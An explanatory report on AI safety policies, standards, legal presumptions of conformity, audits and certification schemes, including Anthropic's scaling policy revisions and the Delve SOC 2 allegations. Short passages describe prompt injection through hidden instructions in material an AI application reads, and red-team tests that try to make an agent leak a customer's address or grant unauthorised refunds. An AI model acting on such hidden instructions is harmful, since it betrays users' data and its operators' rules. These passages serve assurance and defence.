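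Version 3.4 clarified that the threshold for automated AI research is based on a dramatic acceleration in overall progress. Suppose AI progress would fall to half its usual speed without help from AI systems, but continues at its usual speed with their help. The systems have doubled the pace of progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed because overall progress has not sped up. The company explained that it wants to detect the point at which AI begins to improve itself dramatically. The definition fits that aim, but someone who feared heavy dependence on AI systems for research would have set the threshold differently.

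### What could protect a commitment

The easiest safeguard is to publish a comparison with the previous version. In May 2026, Anthropic's list of versions included marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which contained most of the important changes. Its short web summary of version 2.1 also left out the commitment the company had dropped, which readers could find only in the policy's change log. A marked-up text would not help much with a complete rewrite, where almost every line is different. A better record would list every commitment in the old version and mark it as kept, changed or dropped, much as MITRE separates revoked entries from deprecated ones.

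Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) similarly preserves the original wording and target date of a safety goal, which was to build an internal method that finds ways past the company's safeguards as well as the outsiders in its bug bounty do. It records that the company met the goal in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 target. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the policy since the last report, including two revised thresholds. Reporting each model's result under both the old and new thresholds would show whether a revision had changed the verdict.

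A notice period would give critics time to object before a change takes effect. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it comes into force, so it could give no notice. The two or three years that PCI DSS and ISO/IEC 27001 gave their users would be far too long for AI, and any fixed delay would be harmful when a company needs to tighten a rule quickly. The delay could instead apply only when a developer loosens a requirement. The developer might have to wait 90 days, and keep the old requirement for any model already in testing.

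Outside approval of changes would be a stronger safeguard, but Anthropic's policy does not provide for it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust gained a say over reviewers in version 3.2 but has no veto over the policy itself. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review can detect a broken rule, but it would find no violation if the company had relaxed the rule beforehand.

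Law can prevent a company from loosening a commitment on its own, but disclosure laws only require the company to make the change public. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks. They can change it without anyone's permission, but they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic handles these duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a change to its scaling policy may not trigger the requirement. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the compliance framework for containing no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

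A contract could also require a developer to follow a numbered version of its policy, so that later revisions would not change what it owed the customer. Few customers have enough bargaining power to insist on this, but a government that buys AI systems might.

Locking a commitment in place is also risky, because early rules are often wrong. Anthropic's first policy treated an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. The company later decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and made it a prompt for further evaluation instead. An outside body approving such changes would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a genuine mistake, and access to the test results that revealed it.

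## How does citation by others give a framework authority?

Numbered versions also make a document easier to cite, and citations introduce it to people who have never visited the publisher's website. But there are several kinds of citation, and they are evidence of different things.

### Labels, papers, standards and laws

Engineers label detection rules with numbers from the ATT&CK catalogue, such as T1003.001 for password theft from Windows memory, because their colleagues will know what the numbers mean. Thousands of such labels are good evidence that the catalogue is convenient, but they are no evidence that its advice on stopping attacks works.

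Scholars cite documents they disagree with as well as those they trust. Virkud and colleagues found that ATT&CK's labels are a poor guide to the threats a product detects, but their paper still adds to a simple count of ATT&CK's citations. Anyone judging a framework's quality by its citations has to separate the papers that tested it from those that only mentioned it.

Standards contain two kinds of references to other documents. A normative reference is binding on anyone who claims conformity, while an informative one only helps the reader. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 has a normative reference to ISO/IEC 22989:2022, which defines AI terms, so an auditor must use those definitions. The bibliography of ISO/IEC 42001 also lists ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management, but a company can conform without reading it.

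A normative reference is the stronger endorsement, because a mistake in the cited text becomes a mistake in the new standard. But the endorsement may not be independent, since the same ISO and IEC committee wrote all three of these AI documents.

Some standards documents are entirely informative rather than normative. For example, a draft from CEN, one of the two bodies writing the European standards for the AI Act, explains how those standards fit together. According to the consultation notice from BSI, the British standards body, the draft contains no requirements and gives no presumption of conformity.

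A law's reference to a standard gives companies the strongest incentive to adopt it, because the reference can change what happens to them in court or during an inspection. The reference is also evidence that officials or legislators found the standard suitable for a legal purpose, but that purpose may be much narrower than making AI safe.

### What a crosswalk can and cannot match

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one framework to those of another. A bank that has already checked its chatbot against OWASP's list could use one to find out which parts of NIST's framework it has also covered. This makes a second framework easier to adopt, because the bank can reuse its evidence.

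Matching every pair among five frameworks takes ten tables, but matching four of them only to the fifth, central one takes four. A match between any two of those four then depends on two tables. If 90% of the matches in each table are sound and the errors are independent, only 81% of these indirect matches have two sound links.

In the 2025 edition of its list for LLM applications, OWASP added links to related frameworks at the end of many entries. The entry on prompt injection linked to specific techniques in MITRE ATLAS, but the entry on data and model poisoning linked to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a whole. A reader who followed that link would have to work out which of the 72 outcomes in the framework's Core were relevant.

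OWASP linked its "unbounded consumption" entry to CWE-400 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's list of types of software weakness. CWE-400 covers programs that let a user exhaust a limited resource, such as memory or processing time. A company could fix this by limiting how much each request can use. OWASP's entry also covers large bills from paid AI services and attackers who copy a model by collecting its answers. An attacker could send many small requests, stay within every limit, and still collect enough answers to train an imitation. If the company treated the two entries as equivalent, it would mark the risk as fixed after dealing with only part of it.

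*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST, 2024) describes a method for showing such differences. In the method's most exact form, whoever writes a crosswalk states whether two entries are equal, one contains the other, they partly overlap, or they have nothing in common. A plain link shows only that somebody saw a connection. "Unbounded consumption" and CWE-400, for example, partly overlap because each includes cases outside the other.

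### The same evidence, cited twice

Links between catalogues can also make the evidence for a risk look larger than it is. *Not what you've signed up for*, published in 2023 by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, showed that attackers could control AI applications through instructions hidden in material the applications read. One demonstration used Microsoft's Bing chatbot. OWASP cited the paper in its entry on prompt injection.

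In November 2024 MITRE added prompt injection to its list of weaknesses as CWE-1427. That entry cites OWASP's entry and the same paper by Greshake and colleagues, and OWASP's entry links to MITRE's ATLAS. Two of these three respected catalogues belong to MITRE, and MITRE's reference to OWASP added no new test or incident. A reader who follows the links could still wrongly conclude that three groups confirmed prompt injection separately.

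MITRE did add some evidence elsewhere in the entry, listing flaws in real products by CVE number. Those examples don't depend on the reference to OWASP. A reader can judge how well a risk is supported by tracing each citation back to an experiment or incident and counting each experiment or incident once.

### How EN 18286 became part of EU law

The European Union gives some voluntary standards an unusually strong legal effect. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act takes its method from product safety rules rather than from earlier digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation. Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

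In May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for it, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter with which the European Ombudsman opened its inquiry. The Commission replaced the request in 2025 to match the final law. The new request covers the main requirements for high-risk AI, such as systems that employers use to choose between job applicants.

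EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of these standards to reach public enquiry, on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. Companies could then follow it, but doing so gave them no special legal position.

The Commission still had to decide whether the standard did what the law needed. For standards under the AI Act, its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under that checklist, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, other people should be able to repeat its tests, and its requirements should apply to the product rather than to the company's competence or resources. The last criterion is an awkward fit for EN 18286, which covers how a company works, although the part of the AI Act it supports covers that too.

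The Commission approved the standard in Implementing Decision 2026/2274. According to Digital Policy Alert, the decision's publication in the EU's Official Journal gave the standard legal effect on 14 October 2026. The process took almost three years and five months from the first request.

Companies that follow EN 18286 now have a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the presumption, a public authority has to disprove conformity, whereas the company would otherwise have to demonstrate it.

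Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If the company follows EN 18286, an inspector must presume that its management procedures meet Article 17. The company must still show separately, under Articles 9 to 15, that its training data are suitable, that a person can oversee the system, and that the rankings are accurate enough. The presumption also does not cover the separate duties for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, for which the EU has a code of practice.

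The reference in the Official Journal is good evidence that the Commission thinks EN 18286 covers Article 17. But the Commission cited the standard only three months after its adoption, so the reference cannot be evidence that companies using the standard produce safer systems.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not have the same effect

ISO/IEC 42001 also covers how a company manages AI, and far more companies have had time to adopt it. But the European Commission found its aims and its understanding of risk too different from those of the AI Act, and has not cited it in the Official Journal for the Act. Certification to the standard therefore does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act.

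A provider can still use ISO/IEC 42001 as part of its evidence. Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the provider then has to show in its own documents how the standard's requirements meet those of the law. This is more work, but it leaves the provider freer to choose its methods.

A crosswalk could help with that work by showing, for example, that a company's existing procedure for reporting problems also covers part of Article 17. But even if every row were correct, it could not create a presumption of conformity, because only the Commission's citation has that effect.

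### When the law had to wait for the standards

The main duties for high-risk AI were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in already regulated products a year later. EN 18286 gained legal effect more than ten weeks after the first date. The risk management standard was further behind. According to the draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN-CENELEC submitted it to its members for enquiry only in May 2026.

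In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the purpose as giving time for harmonised standards and other support to be ready.

In the preamble to the postponement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), legislators blamed late standards as well as delays in setting up national authorities and the system for assessing conformity. They wrote that these delays together had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

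The new dates may leave just enough time. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months to go from public enquiry to the Official Journal. If the risk-management standard takes as long, companies will have it by around May 2027, about seven months before the first deadline. Serious objections to the draft could use up much of those seven months.

The European Commission could have filled the gap with "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that it had no plan to do so at that stage, though it might issue guidance. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

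### The American route

US policy has long favoured private standards, although the country has no general equivalent of the presumption of conformity for AI. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless this would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead has to explain why.

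Circular A-119, the White House's instructions for this policy, defines a consensus standards body as one that is open to interested parties, balances their interests, follows due process, hears appeals and works by consensus. NIST's AI framework would not qualify as a consensus standard under this definition, because NIST makes the final decision itself.

A government can make a voluntary document mandatory for its own agencies. NIST wrote its Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary guidance, mainly for operators of power grids, banks and other critical services. In May 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it to manage their cybersecurity risks. The framework remained voluntary for private companies.

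Some states give companies a legal defence if they follow a framework. Ohio did this for cybersecurity in a law that took effect in November 2018. If customers sue a business after a data breach, the business can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. When the framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version. Utah and Iowa later passed similar laws.

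Texas has applied the idea to AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of abuses, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm. A company that substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework has a defence, but only if it also found its own violation through an internal review.

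Colorado's AI Act of 2024 named NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A company that discovered and corrected a violation could defend itself if it otherwise complied with either document or an equivalent. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026, while efforts to rewrite it continued. The defence available now may therefore differ from the one in the 2024 text.

California's SB 53, also in force since 1 January 2026, offers no such defence. It requires the largest developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their safety frameworks. A developer can meet this duty by describing its approach, and the law does not name a standard it must follow.

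Courts may find these defences hard to apply because NIST's AI framework sets no pass marks. If two banks reached opposite decisions about the same rate of false mortgage advice, the framework would give a judge little basis for deciding which bank had complied.

Texas ties its defence to the most recent edition of NIST's profile, so NIST can change what a Texan company must do to qualify without a vote in Texas. This keeps the law up to date as attacks change, but if the White House had NIST remove a topic from the profile, the defence would change too. Federal regulations avoid this by incorporating a particular edition of a standard, so a later edition has no effect until the agency adopts it.

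### Private rules with public force

Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint to the Ombudsman rests on a wider objection to harmonised standards. Elected politicians write a broad requirement, and a private committee then decides much of what it means. For recruitment software, the committee might have to decide how many more qualified women than men a system may wrongly reject before the company has to correct it. Statistics alone cannot settle how large a difference is acceptable. If nearly every company follows the committee's answer because of its legal advantages, unelected people have in effect made a rule for the public.

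Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company can meet the AI Act in another way if it proves that its method works. A large company with its own lawyers and engineers can realistically do this. A firm with ten employees may be unable to afford the extra proof, so the standard could be nearly compulsory for the companies with the least influence over its wording.

The postponement of the high-risk duties also weakens this reply. If companies could easily comply without harmonised standards, the EU would have had less reason to delay those duties until more of the standards were ready.

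A stronger reply is that public bodies control which standards gain legal force. The Commission can refuse to cite a weak text, and it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 despite that standard's good reputation. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or remove the reference.

These controls have limits. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the text was properly developed and matches the law. When the law requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, very different thresholds could satisfy it. Parliament can start a review of the committee's choice but cannot impose a different one.

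The EU's highest court has also increased public control over harmonised standards. In the James Elliott Construction case of 2016, it ruled that these standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development. In 2024 it ruled in favour of Public.Resource.Org, a group that had sought free access to toy standards, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

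The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards with legal effect, and EN 18286 has had that effect since October. Yet iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence*, offers it for sale. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards incorporated into law online for non-commercial use. Free access lets people read and criticise a rule, but only after the committee has chosen its contents.

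On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In October, the Commission had proposed wider reforms, including registers to make standards that support EU law easier to find and stronger duties on standards bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. The Commission also wants to cut the average time for writing a European standard from about six years to four. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to consider the proposal (Prompt Media, *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului*, 2026).

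One part of the proposal could make the problem worse by letting companies use some intermediate results of the process to demonstrate conformity before the standard was finished. That might have spared providers of high-risk AI much of their wait. But the Commission has defended the confidentiality of drafts by arguing that they have no legal effect before citation. If an unfinished text can help a company satisfy the law, that defence no longer holds for it, and the public would need to see the text and the objections to it much earlier.

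## What does a certificate show, and when does it mislead?

A company can claim to follow a standard without asking anyone to check. Even under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk AI, such as recruitment software, assess their own compliance. A customer who wants more than the company's word usually asks for a certificate or an auditor's report, and must then decide how far to trust whoever did the checking.

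### Who checks the certifier

A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what a company must do. An assessment scheme adds rules for checking whether it did, such as how auditors choose their samples and what happens when they find a fault. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so a separate certifier audits the company and issues the certificate. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. It usually comes from a national body, such as UKAS in Britain, which inspects the certifier's files and watches its auditors at work.

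Certifiers of management systems work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars them, for example, from certifying a system they helped design in the previous two years. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for those who audit against ISO/IEC 42001, including that the audit team must understand AI as well as auditing. An auditor who has spent her career on factory quality systems might not notice that a company tested its chatbot only in English, although half its users write in Spanish.

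Some well-known certificates are older than these rules. AWS announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Certifiers already had to meet the general rules then, but the requirements on AI expertise were not yet final. Unaccredited firms can sell certificates to ISO/IEC 42001 too, so a customer should look up the certifier in an accreditor's register.

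### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor looks at

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers bank customers' questions. The auditors first read its AI policy, its risk assessment and the list of controls it has chosen. They then interview staff and examine a sample of records. If the company's own rules require it to test every update before release, the auditors might pick 5 of the year's 20 updates and ask for the test results. If two of the five have no results, the company has to correct the fault.

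The auditors do not normally question the chatbot themselves. Even if the company's records showed that 4% of the chatbot's answers about mortgages were false, the company could still pass if a manager had accepted this rate by following the company's procedure for accepting risks. The certificate then lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

Each certificate also has a scope, which may cover only part of a company. AWS's first certificate covered only four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A company can also leave out controls it considers irrelevant from the 38 listed in an annex to ISO/IEC 42001, but it has to justify each omission in a "statement of applicability". A customer who sees only a badge on a website does not know which services or controls the auditors examined.

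A certificate with a suitable scope is still useful. It means somebody outside the company has confirmed that named people are responsible for the chatbot and that the company keeps records of its tests. If the chatbot later harms someone, those records could help investigators find out why.

### An auditor's opinion in place of a certificate

American software companies often offer customers a SOC 2 report instead. SOC (System and Organization Controls) is a family of reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) established in 2011. A SOC 2 report is an attestation report, which gives an auditor's opinion on an organisation's claims about its own controls. It can cover the security, availability and processing integrity of a company's systems, and the confidentiality and privacy of the data in them. Many software vendors promise "compliance" with SOC 2, but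 accountants never use that term in these examinations, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Suppose a company claims to remove former employees' access within a day. The auditor checks 25 of the 200 people who left that year and finds that two kept their access for a month. A Type II report lists both failures, so a customer can judge how serious they are, while an ISO certificate would show only that the company had passed.

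Only a licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report. Other accountants, rather than an accreditor, check the firm's work, and the AICPA requires this peer review every three years.

### When careless companies apply too

A certificate helps customers choose a supplier only if careless companies find it harder to get than careful ones do. The economist Michael Spence made a similar point about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can learn something about an applicant's ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to earn.

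Suppose a certificate brings a company 100 in extra business, and applying costs 40. Careful companies pass 95% of the time, so applying earns them 0.95 × 100 − 40 = 55 on average. Whether careless companies apply depends on how often they pass.

| Careless companies' pass rate | Their average gain from applying | Chance that a holder is careful, if equal numbers of each apply |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +50 | 51% |
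| 60% | +20 | 61% |
| 40% | 0 | 70% |
| 30% | −10 | Careless companies stay out, so all holders are careful |

If careful companies pass an audit 95% of the time and careless ones pass 90% of the time, a customer learns almost nothing from the certificate. When half the applicants are careful, the careful share of certificate holders is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. If careless companies pass only 30% of the time, auditors still make mistakes, but careless companies lose money by applying, so they have no reason to.

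Cheaper applications can attract careless companies. If a certificate is worth 100, a careless company with a 30% chance of passing loses 10 on average when applying costs 40, but gains 10 when it costs 20. Software that reduces the work of an audit helps small, careful companies, but it can also make the certificate less informative unless auditors become stricter.

Companies can also choose their certifier. Suppose nine certifiers pass careless companies 30% of the time and a tenth passes them 90% of the time. If customers treat all ten certificates alike, careless companies will go to the tenth. Accreditation bodies are supposed to find and exclude that certifier.

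A certificate with lax requirements can even be a bad sign. Careless companies may be more likely to seek one, because they have little else to reassure their customers. In a hypothetical market, half of all companies are careful. If 30% of the careful companies and 60% of the careless ones apply, and 95% of the careful applicants and 90% of the careless ones pass, only about 35% of certificate holders are careful.

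### Privacy seals and paid auditors

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman found a similar pattern among websites. He compared about half a million popular sites, some of which displayed a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy certifier. He judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as harmful downloads and junk mail. By this measure, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The gap remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites.

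A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its holders were slightly more trustworthy than other sites. TRUSTe's seal covered privacy practices, not everything SiteAdvisor measured, and Edelman could not observe why each site applied. But someone who took TRUSTe's seal as a general sign of good conduct would have been wrong on average. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping its promised annual checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

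A certifier may be lax because the companies it judges pay it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the usual system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the pollution to check their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

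Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, probably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a company's AI management. But random assignment rules out the possibility that honest auditors happened to attract cleaner factories, which makes this unusually strong evidence about auditors' incentives. Companies that seek ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports also choose and pay their own auditors.

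### Certificates without the practice

An honest auditor can certify a company that follows its procedures mainly when an audit is due. Olivier Boiral interviewed employees of nine certified Canadian organisations for *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage* (2003). Some were enthusiastic about the quality standard, but many followed it as a formality and saw little connection with their work. Nine organisations are too few to show how common this attitude is.

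For *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed 172 ISO-certified companies in China to learn why some put the standard into practice more thoroughly than others. Companies took the standard more seriously when their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish failures. The companies reported on their own practice, so they probably made it look better than it was. Even so, the result suggests that customers make certificates less reliable when they accept them without asking questions.

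Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014, is harder to adopt just for show because it requires five specific protections against common cyberattacks: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user accounts and protection from malicious software. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the company's computers. Companies pay for either certificate and must renew it every year.

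The British government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer cyber-insurance claims, possibly in part because careful organisations are more likely to apply for a certificate. Researchers at Lancaster University checked 200 known vulnerabilities against the networks of small companies and found that the five protections would fully or partly counter nearly all of them. That supports the choice of protections, but it does not show that certificate holders keep them in place all year.

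Despite this evidence, only about 3% of businesses in the government's 2024 cyber security survey said they followed the scheme.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits. It was valued at $300 million. In March 2026, an anonymous author accused it of fraud (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). The author claimed to work for one of Delve's customers and to have investigated the company with people at other customers.

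DeepDelver's central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions and that outside firms signed them without doing independent work. This would defeat the purpose of a SOC 2 report, because the company that helped put the controls in place would also have judged them. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve supplied ready-made minutes for board meetings that never happened. A public page about DeepDelver's employer allegedly listed security measures before the employer had done any of the work. When the employer considered a competitor, Delve reportedly cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a simulated attack on the employer's systems included.

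Much of the supporting evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet containing customers' audit reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis that found nearly identical standard wording in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were identical, word for word, in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word.

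Delve denies the allegations, saying that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It described the supposedly invented evidence as standard templates, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that it gave the same explanation for the similarities between reports. On 3 April the founders called the posts part of a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

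The repeated wording is weaker evidence of fraud than the numbers make it seem. Accountants use model text for their opinions, so honest reports on different companies share many sentences. A repeated mistake points to a common template, which is consistent with Delve's explanation. The allegation that somebody wrote the conclusions before the observation periods ended is more serious, because even an auditor using a template can't know the result in advance. The auditors' working papers would help settle the matter, as they should record what each auditor tested and when.

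Some of Delve's partners and customers distanced themselves from it before anything had been proven. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Inc. reports that the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x said they were moving to rival platforms. According to TechInformed, Delve offered customers free new audits four days after its first reply.

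Another customer, LiteLLM, makes software that connects applications to AI models. Its website had described it as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified", although SOC 2 is not a certification. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced a new report and said the company was working with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, to recertify. LiteLLM and Delve are defendants in a proposed class action over a March data breach at the recruitment company Mercor. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reports that the plaintiffs accuse all three companies of negligently failing to protect personal information.

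So far, none of these events amounts to a finding that Delve committed fraud. The lawsuit is only an accusation, and the breach does not prove fraud, because a company with a genuine SOC 2 report can still suffer one. The report covers only certain controls over a limited period.

### How the accounting profession responded

American accountants were worried about the market for SOC 2 reports before the allegations appeared. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy described software vendors that promised reports within weeks or even hours and referred customers to networks of often small accounting firms. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports from some firms would differ only in the client's logo. Schellman competes with such firms, so it has a commercial reason to criticise them, but a reader with several reports from one firm can check the claim.

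In May the AICPA issued guidance alerting its peer reviewers to the problem, without naming Delve. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the guidance. If a firm's audits appear suspiciously fast, reviewers may now select about five from different partners and compare them. Audits with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let outsiders review its finished work.

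Comparing reports makes copying much easier to find. If a firm copies every report, two are enough to raise suspicion. If one report in ten is defective, a reviewer who picks one at random has a 10% chance of finding a defective report, and a reviewer who picks five has a 41% chance. But peer review applies to accounting firms, so it does not directly control a software company that prepares evidence for them.

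A licensed auditor can still produce a dishonest audit. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the accounting firm BF Borgers had copied old audit papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. Its defective work was used in more than 1,500 SEC filings. The SEC fined the firm $12 million and permanently barred it from such work. Those audits were of companies the SEC supervises, but Oliver points out in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that it is less clear who checks the SOC 2 reports private companies use to win contracts.

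Companies that pay for a SOC 2 report can do some of the checking themselves. IANS recommends that they confirm their auditor designed its own tests, and that they pick 5 to 10 of their own controls at random and check that the evidence for them exists. A customer could ask a supplier for the same evidence. If the supplier handles medical records, this would cost little compared with a breach. A company with hundreds of minor suppliers could not afford to check them all and would have to concentrate on the riskiest.

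### Newer schemes for AI products

Several organisations now sell assessments that examine AI products more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The company being assessed pays for each of these, as companies did under Gujarat's old system.

AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines an audit of a company's controls with attempts to make its agent misbehave. A tester might try to get a customer-service agent to reveal another customer's address or promise a refund the company does not allow. The certificate lasts a year, and the certified company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months. The Underwriting Company approves the auditors and also arranges insurance.

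The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, launched STAR for AI in October 2025. At Level 1, a company publishes its answers to a questionnaire about its AI controls. The questions come from a catalogue of 243 controls. At Level 2, the company also needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and software scores its answers. A company could get Level 1 with false answers, but customers and former employees can challenge them because they are public. Level 2 adds an outside audit, but the audit mainly covers how the company manages its AI rather than how its model behaves.

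BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells certification. It announced three AI schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each covers.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An agent's controls and its behaviour under attack | A one-year certificate, with tests every three months |
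| STAR for AI, Level 1 | Nothing: the company assesses itself | A public entry in a register |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | AI management, plus scored answers to a questionnaire | A public entry that relies on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| BSI's LLM performance assessment | The answers of a finished application | An evaluation with strengths and areas to improve |
| BSI's AI risk management assessment | How a company manages one product's risks | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |
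| BSI's biometric assessment | Technical documents, quality management and, where relevant, models and data | Preparation for EU certification, while the scheme is a pilot |

BSI's performance assessment comes closest to testing what customers experience. It examines the finished application, including the company's own data, instructions and filters, and can measure whether answers are correct and whether they are abusive. A bank, for example, could learn how often its chatbot gives false mortgage advice. But good accuracy scores are not evidence of security, because a chatbot that answers ordinary questions well may still reveal private data when an attacker manipulates it.

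The certificate from BSI's risk management assessment needs more careful reading because the documents it refers to, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, give guidance rather than requirements with pass marks. BSI's assessors therefore have to decide how much risk management is enough. A customer would need to know the criteria they used, which the documents' titles do not show.

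The biometric scheme shows how accreditation differs from legal authority. It covers uses such as emotion recognition and identifying people at a distance, for which the AI Act can require an outside assessment. Only a "notified body", an assessor that a national government has designated, can issue the official certificate. BSI is still seeking that status. The Dutch accreditor has recognised a competitor, DEKRA, as competent to assess the same kinds of system, but Biometric Update reports that DEKRA has not announced a designation either.

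According to a survey BSI cited at the launch, 67% of business leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. This suggests that such certificates will sell, but it doesn't show that the assessments can distinguish safe products from unsafe ones. The websites Edelman studied also displayed seals because visitors trusted the seals.

### When the model changes

Even an accurate assessment becomes less useful as the product changes. A SOC 2 Type II report covers a period that has already ended. If it covers all of 2025 and a customer reads it in October 2026, the evidence is roughly nine to 21 months old. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to ask what has changed since the report, such as the supplier's security team or its own suppliers.

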